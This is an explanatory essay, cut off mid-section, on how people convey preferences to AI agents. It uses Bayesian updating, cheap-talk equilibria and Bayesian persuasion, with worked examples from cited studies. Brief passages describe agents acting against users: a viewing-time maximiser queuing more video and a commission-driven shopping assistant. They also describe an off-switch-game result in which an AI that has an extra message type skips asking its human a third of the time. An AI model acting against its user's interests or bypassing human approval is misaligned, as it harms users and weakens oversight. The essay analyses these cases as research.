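Suppose an agent wants to know whether a listener prefers jazz or pop. It asks her to choose between two songs, and assumes that each answer reflects her real preference 80% of the time. Someone who prefers jazz is then four times as likely to answer "jazz" as someone who prefers pop (0.8 against 0.2). Each such answer therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers jazz by 4, and after *n* of them

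$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times 4^n .$$

The table shows the agent's probability that she prefers jazz, for three different priors.

| Answers in favour of jazz | Prior of 50% | Prior of 30% | Prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 63% | 4% |
| 2 | 94% | 87% | 14% |
| 3 | 98% | 96% | 39% |
| 4 | over 99% | 99% | 72% |
| 5 | over 99% | over 99% | 91% |
| 6 | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |

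If the agent must be 95% sure before it plays jazz, she needs three answers when the prior is 30% and six when it is 1%. The number of answers rises slowly as the prior falls, because each extra answer makes up for a fourfold drop in the prior odds. Even a one-in-a-million prior takes only 13 answers.

The number of answers needed also depends on how much the agent trusts them. If it thinks her answers are right only 60% of the time, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5, and getting from 1% to 95% takes 19 right answers. If it assumes they are right 80% of the time, and she does get one in five wrong, she needs ten answers on average, because each wrong answer cancels a right one and she needs six more right than wrong.

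### When the person misjudges the prior

A listener who wrongly believes that the prior is even will stop after three answers. If the prior was really 1%, the agent then gives jazz a probability of 39% and keeps playing pop. The opposite mistake does less harm. If she assumes a prior of 1% when it is really 30%, she gives three more answers than necessary, but the agent does play jazz.

The economist Svetlana Kosterina studies a cautious way to handle this problem in Bayesian persuasion. Her sender knows only a set of priors that the receiver might hold, and plans as if the worst of them were true. For example, a drug company may have to design a trial knowing only that the regulator's confidence in the drug's safety is above some minimum. By the same logic, a listener who knows only that the prior is at least 1% should give six answers. If she can't put a minimum on the prior, no number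 of answers is certain to be enough. It is easier to watch what the agent plays and stop when it changes.

### When the two start from different beliefs

A person who already knows her preference needs to know the agent's prior, but she doesn't need a prior of her own. Her own prior matters if she must arrange for evidence before she knows what it will show.

Suppose a musician wants a streaming service to recommend her new song. She thinks there is a 60% chance that listeners will like it, while the service's agent puts the chance at 20%. The agent will recommend the song to a share of listeners equal to its estimate. She can arrange a public trial whose result is correct 80% of the time.

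A good verdict would raise the agent's probability to 50%, and a bad one would lower it to 6%. The musician thinks a good verdict has probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, so she expects the agent's probability to average 31% after the trial. The agent thinks a good verdict has probability 0.32, so it expects the average to stay at 20%. If they had started from the same prior, she would also have expected no change on average and would have had no reason to hold the trial.

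If the agent had started at 90%, the musician would expect the trial to lower its probability to 85% on average, so she would do better without it. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) gives conditions under which a sender prefers less informative evidence when the receiver's belief is more favourable than her own. This example meets those conditions.

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, show that under certain conditions a sender can gain from persuasion for almost every pair of sender and receiver priors, even in problems where she could gain nothing if they shared a prior. The main condition is that the receiver's action depends on its beliefs only through the expected value of some quantity, as the agent's recommendations do here.

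*Slow persuasion* (2019) points out that the musician can also keep track of what the agent believes if she knows both priors. She and the agent see the same evidence, so the ratio between their odds never changes. Her prior odds were 1.5 and the agent's were 0.25, a sixth of hers. When a good verdict raises her odds to 6, she can work out that the agent's are now 1.

### A preference the agent has ruled out

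If the agent gives a preference a prior probability of zero, no feedback can teach it that preference, because Bayes' rule updates the prior by multiplying it, and zero times anything is zero. More feedback can even make the agent more confident in something false.

Suppose an agent assumes that every listener either likes jazz and accepts 80% of its jazz suggestions, or dislikes jazz and accepts 20%. A listener who mildly likes jazz accepts 60%, so after 100 suggestions she has accepted 60 and refused 40. The refusals cancel 40 of the acceptances, and the remaining 20 multiply the odds that she likes jazz by 4²⁰, or about a trillion. The agent is now practically certain that she will accept 80% of its suggestions, and another 100 suggestions with the same results would make it even more certain.

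Researchers often restrict an agent's options in this way to keep the calculation manageable. In one task for testing language models, a traveller's preferences consist of weights on a flight's departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and each weight takes one of five values. A traveller who cares mostly about legroom can't convey that to an agent that assumes only these four features matter.

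Designers can avoid this problem by giving some probability to every preference they can think of, or by letting the agent add new possibilities as it goes. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) took the second approach in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, where they had language models play Twenty Questions. Each model kept a list of animals that fitted the answers so far, and could add to it after every question. The researchers describe adding animals as a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating, since nobody can list every animal in advance.

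### Paying to describe a preference

A person may decide that correcting the agent's assumptions isn't worth the effort of giving feedback. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models someone who describes her taste to a generative AI that already knows how tastes vary across the population. Her taste is a single number θ, which could represent the political leaning she wants for a news article. The population's tastes follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

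She chooses how precisely to describe her taste. The AI receives a description *s*, which equals θ plus random noise, and it knows how noisy the description is. By Bayes' rule, its best output is a weighted average:

$$\text{output} = (1-w)\,s + w\,\mu .$$

The weight *w* on the average taste depends on how noisy the description is. If she says nothing, *w* is 1 and she gets the default output μ. A more precise description brings *w* closer to 0. Her expected loss is

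$$w^2(\theta-\mu)^2 + w(1-w)\,\sigma^2 - \frac{\lambda}{2}\ln w .$$

The first term comes from the pull towards the average, and the second comes from the noise in her description. Their sum is the *fidelity error*, the expected squared gap between what she wanted and what she got. The last term is her effort, weighted by λ. Since this term grows without limit as *w* approaches 0, nobody describes their own taste perfectly. She can also do the task without the AI and get exactly what she wants, at a fixed loss Γ.

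Let μ = 0 and σ = λ = 1, and let *d* be the distance between a person's taste and the average. The formulas then give a simple rule. Anyone with *d* below about 0.87 accepts the default, and anyone further out who uses the AI chooses the precision that gives

$$w = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{4d^2-3}} .$$

The table uses this rule, with a cost of 1.2 for working alone.

| Distance from average taste | What she does | Average distance of her output | Fidelity error | Cost of effort | Total loss |
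|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accepts the default | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | Accepts the default | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1 | Describes her taste | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 2 | Describes her taste | 1.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 3 | Works alone | 3 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

About 61% of people accept the default, 37% describe their taste and just over 1% work alone. Castro and colleagues prove that the groups always come in this order as tastes become more unusual, and that people with more unusual tastes always lose at least as much in total as people with more common ones. However, the largest fidelity errors occur among people just inside the default group, who find the default barely good enough to keep and so accept a result that doesn't reflect what they wanted.

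The AI in this model is literal in that it uses the precision of a description only to decide how far to trust it. A long description is also evidence of an unusual taste, because people with ordinary tastes write nothing and those with the most unusual tastes write the most. A pragmatic agent would use that evidence and give the average less weight, though people might then change how much they write.

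### How outputs become more alike

On average, a person's output with the AI is no further from the population's mean than her taste is. Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the AI, the outputs vary less than people's tastes do, and that the outputs become more alike as describing a taste takes more effort. When λ = 1 and nobody works alone, their formulas give the outputs roughly half the variance of the tastes.

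The default also passes on any bias in the AI's prior. Suppose two people have tastes of −0.5 and 0.5, and the AI's default moves from 0 to 0.1. Both still accept it. One person's loss rises from 0.25 to 0.36 and the other's falls to 0.16, so the average loss rises by only 0.01 even though both outputs shift by 0.1. A company that monitored only user satisfaction could easily miss the shift. Castro and colleagues show that the shift in society's average output never exceeds the AI's own bias. The shift vanishes as the effort of either describing a taste or working alone falls to zero, and it approaches the full bias as both take very large amounts of effort.

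A prior that is too narrow mainly harms people with unusual tastes, because the AI pulls their outputs further towards the average. A prior that is slightly too wide can reduce the population's total loss when everyone uses the AI, because people who describe their tastes benefit more from the same effort and people who accept the default are unaffected.

The problem can compound if each new AI learns its prior from the previous one's outputs. If everyone uses the AI and all tastes lie within a fixed distance of the average, the outputs become identical after finitely many rounds. The AI then gives every other taste a probability of zero, so descriptions no longer change its outputs, even if describing a taste later takes almost no effort. If that effort falls fast enough before the outputs become identical, their full variety can return. If tastes follow a normal distribution, some people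 are always unusual enough to keep describing theirs, so the outputs never become identical. Castro and colleagues believe that the variance of the outputs still shrinks to zero in the long run, but they haven't proved it.

The option of working alone keeps an AI's outputs from losing their variety, since some people will stop using the AI when its outputs become too uniform. In simulations, the work these people did alone entered the next AI's training data and made it useful to them again, so they came back and the cycle restarted. Adding human work to the training data also helps if it comes from people with unusual tastes. The outputs kept a variance of 0.57 when 1% of the data came from the people with the most unusual tastes, but only 0.05 when 50% came from people near the average.

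Castro and colleagues chose these parameters to illustrate the model and did not fit them to data, so the numbers can't be used to predict how much any real product will homogenise writing. The model also assumes that users know the AI's prior and that the AI applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

### Whether language models update like Bayesians

Some learning agents have no prior and repeat actions that have been rewarded, but a language model behaves as if it expects people to have certain preferences. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that, without specific training, models often rely on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

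*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model learns a traveller's preferences in the flight task described above, by comparing its recommendations with those of an ideal Bayesian assistant. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller preferred. Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, agreed with the assistant about a third of the time, as chance would predict. After training on travellers' true choices, it agreed 69% of the time. Training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which include sensible guesses that turn out to be wrong, raised agreement to 84%. This training method comes from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that models can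 carry the skill over to new domains.

Newer models can do much better without special training if they can reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues asked models to identify fictional proteins from experimental results, and gave them the prior and the other probabilities they needed. Models that had to answer immediately soon strayed far from the correct posterior. With step-by-step reasoning, recent open models calculated it almost exactly. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly until the researchers let it run code, after which it matched the ideal Bayesian.

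Models aren't given these probabilities in an ordinary conversation, and inferring preferences there is harder. In *CUPID* (2025), models had to infer what a user wanted from earlier conversations. Even when they saw only the relevant conversations, their precision stayed below 70%. A common error was to infer what anyone making that request would probably want, despite evidence that this user wanted something else. *BayesBench* (2026) tested whether models could identify a user's type from up to 50 film ratings, without the films' titles. Larger models gave more probability to the right type as they saw more ratings, but still less than a Bayesian calculation would. In the benchmark's tests of how models update, small models updated too little on evidence, and large ones sometimes updated too much when it was lopsided.

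So a person talking to a language model can't count on each answer multiplying the odds by a known number. The number may also change during a conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates became less Bayesian as interactions went on. According to the review *Everything Is Prediction*, the order in which a model sees examples can affect its predictions, which shouldn't happen in a Bayesian calculation like the one about jazz. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no effect of order in their two trained models when they shuffled the first four rounds.

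A model also probably doesn't have a single prior for a person to know. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring at least 95% on a review site. When they asked in separate chats, the answers usually broke basic rules of probability. Within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke them in only 10% of cases. These were forecasts about public events, but if the same holds for beliefs about users, asking a model in one chat what it assumes about you may reveal little about what it will assume in the next.

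### Feedback for a receiver with an unknown prior

A person with a common preference can often just accept the default, but someone with an unusual preference should state it outright, probably more than once. If an agent gives a preference a prior of 1% and treats the person's statement as 99% reliable, one statement raises the probability only to 50%. A second, independent and equally reliable piece of evidence raises it to 99%. With a language model, it makes sense to include both pieces of evidence in the same conversation and to repeat them if the conversation grows long.

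She should also be careful about relying on what the agent will infer from her choice of what to mention. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies the reverse situation, in which an algorithm picks a few facts to show a human. A selection designed for a reader who considers why those facts were chosen can mislead a reader who takes them at face value, and can do so arbitrarily badly. If the same holds when a human picks the facts, a person who doesn't know how the agent reads her feedback is safer choosing facts that make sense at face value.

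Designers can make the agent's prior easier to see. Filbry and colleagues suggest that AI systems for scientific research keep an explicit record of their beliefs, which would keep those beliefs consistent between conversations and let people inspect them. A personal assistant could also record its guesses about its user, who could then correct the wrong ones directly. Without such a record, a user can test the agent on a case where her preference and the common one would lead to different outputs. A writer who likes short abstracts can ask for an abstract without mentioning length and see how long it is.

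## Cheap talk when the agent's objective differs from the human's

In the examples so far, an agent that had learned the person's preferences exactly would have done what she wanted. Some agents wouldn't, because their developers built them to pursue something else as well. A video service trained to maximise viewing time may queue another hour even when it has correctly inferred that the viewer wants to stop. A shopping assistant may recommend a kettle that earns its operator a higher commission. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of negotiation agents that try to win concessions.

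Developers also often penalise a language model during training for moving far from its original behaviour. A model trained this way may give a user less of an unusual style than she asked for, even when it fully understands the request. More evidence of what she wants can overcome a prior, but it doesn't remove this penalty.

### Why exact reports break down

Suppose a landlord pays for the electricity and has tuned a tenant's lamp to run slightly dimmer than the tenant would like. Let *t* be the setting the lamp's agent would choose if it knew the tenant's preferences exactly, and let *t* + *b* be the setting she likes best. If the agent chooses *x*, it loses (*x* − *t*)² and she loses (*x* − *t* − *b*)². Both know *b*. The tenant also knows *t*, but the agent knows only that *t* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

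Let *b* be 0.05 and *t* be 0.40, so that she wants a setting of 0.45. If the agent believes whatever she reports, she does best to report 0.45. An agent that learns from many tenants will find that reports run 0.05 too high, and will subtract 0.05. She then gains by reporting 0.50, the agent learns to subtract 0.10, and so on. The agent can learn these corrections just by fitting its estimates to the data, without assuming that anyone is lying. A video service could do the same by comparing what viewers ask for with how long they watch.

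Exact reports can't be an equilibrium, because whatever discount the agent applies, she wants to add 0.05 more. She may still be able to convey something, since a message doesn't have to be precise to be meaningful, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk*. If the agent only ever draws one of a few conclusions, even the smallest exaggeration available may push the lamp well past the setting she wants.

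### Intervals instead of exact reports

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium in effect reports only which of several intervals contains her value. A short calculation gives the intervals for the lamp.

Let the cuts between intervals be *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, with *t*₀ = 0 and *t_N* = 1. When the agent hears that *t* lies in a certain interval, it does best to choose the midpoint. A tenant whose *t* falls exactly on a cut must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, since otherwise people just beside the cut would prefer to send the wrong one. Her ideal setting must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

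$$t_j + b = \frac12\left(\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2} + \frac{t_j+t_{j+1}}{2}\right).$$

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

$$t_{j+1} - t_j = (t_j - t_{j-1}) + 4b ,$$

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. The *N* lengths must add up to 1, which fixes the length of the lowest interval:

$$\ell_1 = \frac{1 - 2bN(N-1)}{N} .$$

A length has to be positive, so *N* intervals are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1.

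With *b* = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so she can use at most three. Their lengths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the cuts are at 0.133 and 0.467. The agent responds to the three messages by setting the lamp to 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. A tenant at the upper cut wants 0.467 + 0.05 = 0.517, which is 0.217 away from both 0.3 and 0.733, so she is indifferent between those two settings, as the equilibrium requires.

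The tenant with *t* = 0.40 wants 0.45 and belongs in the middle interval, which gets her 0.3. Her only way to ask for a brighter lamp would get her 0.733, which is further from 0.45, so she tells the truth.

The agent's expected loss is the variance of *t* that remains after the message:

$$\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3} .$$

The first term is the loss from *N* equal intervals, which the human and the agent would use if they shared an objective. The second term is the loss added by making the intervals unequal, which gives her a reason to report the true interval. With three intervals and *b* = 0.05, the total loss is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if she sends no message.

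| Difference in objectives, *b* | Most intervals possible | Agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |

The lowest interval is always the shortest, so the agent learns most from people who ask for a dim lamp. Everyone is tempted to overstate how much light they need, so a modest request is believable, while "very bright" remains vague.

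This vagueness hurts the tenant too. In every equilibrium she loses *b*² more than the agent does, so her average loss with three intervals is 0.018. If she always reported *t* exactly and the agent believed her, she would lose only 0.0025. Before learning *t*, she would want to commit to exact reports, but cheap talk gives her no way to do so.

When a penalty holds the agent near a default, its disagreement with a person grows as her ideal moves away from that default. Suppose her ideal brightness lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent loses the squared distance from her ideal plus a quarter of the squared distance from a default of 0.5. If it learns that she wants 0.9, it chooses 0.82, but she can get exactly 0.9 by claiming to want 1. The indifference condition then gives an equilibrium with cuts at 0.691, 0.573, 0.528 and so on towards 0.5, with matching cuts below the default.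 Each interval is about 2.6 times as long as the next one towards the default. People with tastes close to the default can therefore describe them almost exactly, while anyone who wants more than 0.691 can only convey "much brighter" and gets 0.78.

### When the agent ignores the message

For every value of *b*, there is also an equilibrium in which the agent ignores her messages and always chooses 0.5. She then has no reason to make them informative, and since they contain no information, the agent is right to ignore them. Economists call this *babbling*. Something similar could happen with a "not interested" button. If a service ignores it, users may press it carelessly or not at all, and the service will then find in its data that the button predicts nothing.

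Babbling is still an equilibrium when the human and the agent want the same thing, as in the lawn game's bad equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin give the example of an applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low, and a firm that considers both equally likely. The table lists the applicant's payoff first, then the firm's.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
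| Low ability | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If she states her ability and the firm believes her, her average payoff is 1.5 and the firm's is 2. If the firm ignores her, it always offers the undemanding job, and their average payoffs fall to 0.5 and 1.5.

Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd in this case, because the applicant and the firm share a language. Listeners start from what words usually mean and ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. An applicant with high ability wants the firm to think her ability is high, and one with low ability doesn't. Farrell and Rabin therefore call a claim of high ability *self-signalling*, and expect listeners to believe it. But if the demanding job paid the applicant 2 whatever her ability, everyone would claim high ability. The claim would no longer be self-signalling, and cheap talk could convey nothing.

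In the lamp example, when *b* is 0.05, there are equilibria with one, two and three intervals, and the agent's expected losses are 0.083, 0.023 and 0.016 respectively. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under further assumptions, before the sender learns her value both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, so it is a natural choice if they can agree on one.

But the most informative equilibrium isn't always plausible. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, the applicant knows which of two tasks is worth doing. The firm will hire her as a well-paid manager if she keeps this to herself, but will pay her less if she reveals it. In one equilibrium she reveals it, but only because the firm interprets anything she says, even a refusal to answer, as naming one of the tasks. If the firm understood "I won't tell you", she would say that instead. The same problem could arise if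 a feedback form offers two answers and the agent counts a skipped question as one of them.

### The difficulty of finding a good equilibrium

The lamp's equilibria are easy to calculate because *t* is a single number and both losses are simple. Babichenko and colleagues studied games with any payoffs, in which the sender might know any of a finite list of facts and the receiver chooses from a finite list of actions. Finding a babbling equilibrium in such a game is trivial, but they proved that deciding whether any equilibrium gives the sender more than babbling is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether any gives the receiver more. Nobody knows a method that solves all large cases of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time.

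Approximating the sender's best equilibrium is also hard, but the proof covers only approximations within 1/113,792 of the best payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1. Babichenko and colleagues did not try to make this gap as large as possible, so the proof leaves open whether a fast method could always get within, say, 1%.

The problem becomes manageable if the receiver has only two actions or the sender could know only a few facts. An agent that only decides whether to send a notification is therefore an easy case, however complicated the user's preferences are. The sender never needs more messages than there are facts she might know.

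If the sender could commit to a rule, linear programming would find her best one quickly. Without commitment, every message she sends must be the one she prefers at that moment. She also can't invent a new message, because the receiver wouldn't know what it meant. Babichenko and colleagues show that the combination of these two restrictions makes the problem hard. In one of their examples, the sender gets 0 if she babbles, 1/2 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium and 1 if she can commit.

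### A limited channel and the off switch

A message channel can have side effects even when the human and the AI share the same payoffs. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI that can act immediately, ask a human first or shut itself down. If the AI asks, the human either approves the action or switches the AI off. The human and the AI want the same outcome, but each knows something the other doesn't.

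In one example, the AI has a script for deleting files. The script suits either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the AI knows which. Only the human knows which version her computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the script is worth 0.

| The human's version | Script for 1.0 | Script for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

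If the AI always asks, the human does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on 1.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs the older script without asking and asks only about the newer one. The human can then tell from the AI's question which script the AI has, even without a separate message.

Garber and colleagues then let both sides send messages before the AI decides. Adding more possible messages never lowers the best payoff they can achieve together. If the AI can report everything it sees, it can always ask first without lowering that payoff. If the human can report everything she sees, the AI never needs to ask. However, Garber and colleagues proved that giving the AI a single extra message can take it from always asking to hardly ever asking.

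A small example shows how an extra message can have this effect. The AI has script A, B or C, the human has machine 1, 2 or 3, and all nine combinations are equally likely. Not running the script is again worth 0.

| The human's machine | Script A | Script B | Script C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 5 |
| 3 | −1 | −10 | −10 |

- If the AI can't send messages, it does best to ask every time. The human approves on machines 1 and 2, for an average of 1.11.
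- If it must send one of two messages, the best plan is to use one for B and the other for C. The human then approves B only on machine 1 and C only on machine 2. Neither message suits A, and with A the AI does better to run the script without asking. The average rises to 1.44, but the AI now acts alone a third of the time.
- If it has three messages, one for each script, it does best to ask every time again, and the average rises to 1.56.

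Garber and colleagues show with another example that removing some of the messages the human can send can also make the AI ask less. A designer who wants an AI to ask before acting therefore can't assume that letting users tell it slightly more will help, or that letting them tell it less will make it more cautious. These results show that such cases exist but not how common they are, and they assume that the human is rational, that asking carries no penalty and that there is only one decision.

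### AI senders that learn from rewards

Two studies from 2026 make an AI the sender, so they don't test how well people can steer an agent with feedback. Some of the mechanisms could also apply when a person is the sender.

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, simulated a sender that learns by reinforcement. The sender sees one of 21 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1 and sends one of 21 messages, which have no meaning at the start. It keeps a running estimate of how well each message has paid off for each value. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate, but occasionally sends one at random. The receiver always knows how the sender currently chooses messages and responds with the best estimate of the value.

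When the sender and receiver shared an objective, babbling didn't last. If the sender happens to use one message slightly more often for high values, the receiver responds to it with a slightly higher action. That raises both players' payoffs when the value is high, so the sender uses the message for high values even more. In 1,000 runs that started from babbling, the players always gained at least 98% of what perfect communication would have added to their payoff. Calvano and colleagues proved that, in this setting, learning can't settle on anything worse.

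In these runs, the sender never ended up communicating perfectly, even when it started out that way. Because the sender sometimes sends random messages, the receiver responds to an extreme message with an action closer to the middle. The sender then gains by exaggerating, so it ends up using the same message for several of the most extreme values. Reducing the randomness very slowly nearly always avoided this problem.

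When the sender wanted higher actions than the receiver did, learning never settled. Calvano and colleagues proved that none of the Crawford-Sobel equilibria is stable under this kind of learning, unless the difference in objectives is tiny compared with the spacing of the values. In simulations, the sender grouped the highest values under one or a few messages. Below them, almost every value had its own message, but the sender kept learning to use a higher value's message instead, so the meanings shifted constantly. The receiver kept up, and both players averaged higher payoffs than in the best Crawford-Sobel equilibrium.

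A person who learns by trial and error which feedback works might also reach an informative code, even if nobody explains the buttons to her. But these simulations ran for 10 to 100 million rounds, and no individual gives that much feedback. The receiver also always knew the sender's current habits, whereas a real agent has to estimate them from limited data. Calvano and colleagues suspect that communication would become less informative if the receiver lagged behind changes in the sender's habits.

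They also assume that the receiver doesn't try to influence what the algorithm learns. They leave that case for future research, but conjecture that a patient receiver could eventually get the messages it wants, at least from an algorithm that takes future rewards into account. If so, a human receiver could teach the AI through her responses to its advice.

### Language models as senders

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the sender's role in the Crawford-Sobel game. Each model was given *t*, the difference *b* and the payoff rule, and wrote one short message. In nearly 40,000 trials with *b* between 0 and 0.12, the models reported *t* + *b* and almost never reported intervals unless the prompt suggested it. With *b* = 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of *t* + *b*.

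A receiver that knows this habit can subtract *b* and recover *t* exactly. The messages therefore contained between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. These averages exclude Llama 3.3, which broke the required format too often. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

In another condition, the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. Four models that reason before answering then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have remembered the formula, a textbook result, instead of working it out. Using intervals also usually lowered the sender's payoff, because the receiver was a statistical procedure already fitted to the sender's messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore caution that their results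 don't show what the models would do if being vague raised the sender's payoff.

The same arithmetic applies to a human sender. Suppose the tenant always adds 0.05 to her report and the agent has learned to subtract it. The agent then loses nothing, and she loses 0.0025, far less than the 0.018 she would lose with three intervals. This isn't an equilibrium, because she could do better by adding 0.10. But if she exaggerates out of habit and doesn't keep adjusting to the agent, both are better off than two fully strategic players would be.

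People may be less strategic than the theory assumes. In laboratory studies that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review, people conveyed less information as their interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predict, but often more than the most informative equilibrium allows. The participants were not training an AI, and users who know that an algorithm is adjusting to them may behave differently.

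## Committing in advance to a rule for giving feedback

A person whose objective differs from the agent's may do better than cheap talk allows if she can commit to her feedback rule in advance. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the model of such commitment, Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, which excludes offering rewards or making an action easier.

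Economists call the rule a *signalling scheme*. For each fact that might be true, it gives the probability of sending each signal. The agent knows these probabilities and uses them to update its prior when it receives a signal. It then takes the action that suits it best.

### An agent that asks too rarely

In a constructed example, an AI office assistant sends emails and books travel for its user. It needs her permission for 30% of tasks. She can tell which tasks these are, but the assistant can't. It gains 1 point if it asks when it needs permission, loses 1 if it asks when it doesn't, and gets 0 if it goes ahead without asking. It therefore asks only if it estimates at least a 1/2 probability that it needs permission. She wants it to ask every time, because she likes to know what it is doing.

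Without any information, the agent's probability stays at 0.3 and it never asks. If she flags exactly the tasks that need permission, it asks about those 30%. But each flag then makes the agent certain, when a probability of 1/2 would have been enough. She can therefore flag some of the other tasks too. If she flags a fraction *x* of them, the agent's posterior after a flag is

$$P(\text{needs permission} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7x} ,$$

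which is at least 1/2 as long as *x* is no more than 3/7.

| Her rule | Tasks flagged | Posterior after a flag | Tasks the agent asks about | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0% | none | 0% | 0 |
| Flag tasks that need permission | 30% | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Flag those and 3/7 of the others | 60% | 1/2 | 60% | 0 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 0.3 | 0% | 0 |

The 3/7 rule doubles the number of questions without deceiving the agent, which knows that half of the flags are unnecessary. *Non-Bayesian Information Design* (Lin, 2026) gives a similar example about recommendation letters. One candidate in five is suitable for a job, and a professor wants every candidate hired. His best rule is to recommend every suitable candidate and a quarter of the rest, which gets 40% of all candidates hired.

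*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) proves the general formula. If the prior *p* is below 1/2, the sender should flag a fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) of the other cases, and the receiver then acts as the sender wants in a share 2*p* of all cases. The paper also shows that the receiver gains nothing. In the example, the agent chooses correctly for 70% of tasks under the 3/7 rule, the same share as if it never asked.

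### Posteriors that average out to the prior

No rule can make the agent ask about more than 60% of tasks. Under any signalling scheme, the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average out to the prior. This condition is called *Bayes plausibility*:

$$\sum_s \pi_s\, \mu_s = \mu_0 .$$

Here μ₀ is the prior, μ_s is the posterior after signal *s*, and π_s is how often that signal occurs. Under the 3/7 rule, the agent's posterior is 1/2 for 60% of tasks and 0 for the rest, which averages to 0.3. If the agent asks about a share *q* of tasks, its posterior is at least 1/2 for each of those tasks, so the average over all tasks is at least *q*/2. Since the average is 0.3, *q* can't exceed 0.6.

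Conversely, for any set of posteriors that averages out to the prior, there is a signalling scheme that produces it. The user can therefore choose posteriors directly, and a graph of her payoff against the agent's belief shows which are best. In this example, her payoff is 0 for beliefs below 1/2 and 1 for all others. If she splits the prior into two posteriors, her expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between those two points on the graph. The highest expected payoffs she can reach across all priors form the graph's *concave closure*, and finding it is called *concavification*. Here, the closure rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 1/2, then stays flat. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6, which is the user's best expected payoff.

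If the agent is harder to convince and asks only when its belief reaches 3/4, the line in the same picture rises more slowly, and its height at 0.3 is 0.4. The user can then flag only one in seven of the tasks that don't need permission.

### Sharing everything when objectives match

Now suppose the user has the same payoffs as the agent and only wants it to ask when it needs permission. If the agent believes it needs permission with probability *p*, asking is worth 2*p* − 1 and not asking is worth 0. The agent picks the better option, so both of them get the larger value. Plotted against *p*, this payoff is flat up to 1/2 and then slopes upwards. The highest line between two points on the graph joins its ends, at beliefs of 0 and 1, so the user should make the agent certain whether it needs permission. Honest flags do this and give both of them 0.3 on average, while the 3/7 rule gives them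 0.

Full disclosure is optimal whenever the human and the agent share an objective. Each action's expected payoff changes in a straight line as the agent's belief changes, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The highest of several straight lines never curves downwards, so spreading the agent's possible beliefs further apart can't lower the average payoff, and full disclosure spreads them as far as possible. The human also has no reason to depart from full disclosure, so she doesn't need to commit to it in advance.

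A small disagreement between the user and the agent is enough to change which rule is best for her. Suppose a question is worth 1 to her when the agent needs permission and 0.1 when it doesn't. Honest flags are then worth 0.30 to her and the 3/7 rule is worth 0.33. She gains 0.03 by switching to the 3/7 rule, and the agent loses 0.3. But if she can't commit to either rule, she will want to flag every task, the agent will ignore her flags, and she will get 0. When she and the agent almost agree, being able to commit matters much more to her than finding the best rule.

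Different objectives don't always make it worth hiding something, however. The tenant in the lamp example would do best to commit to exact reports.

### What can bind a person to the rule

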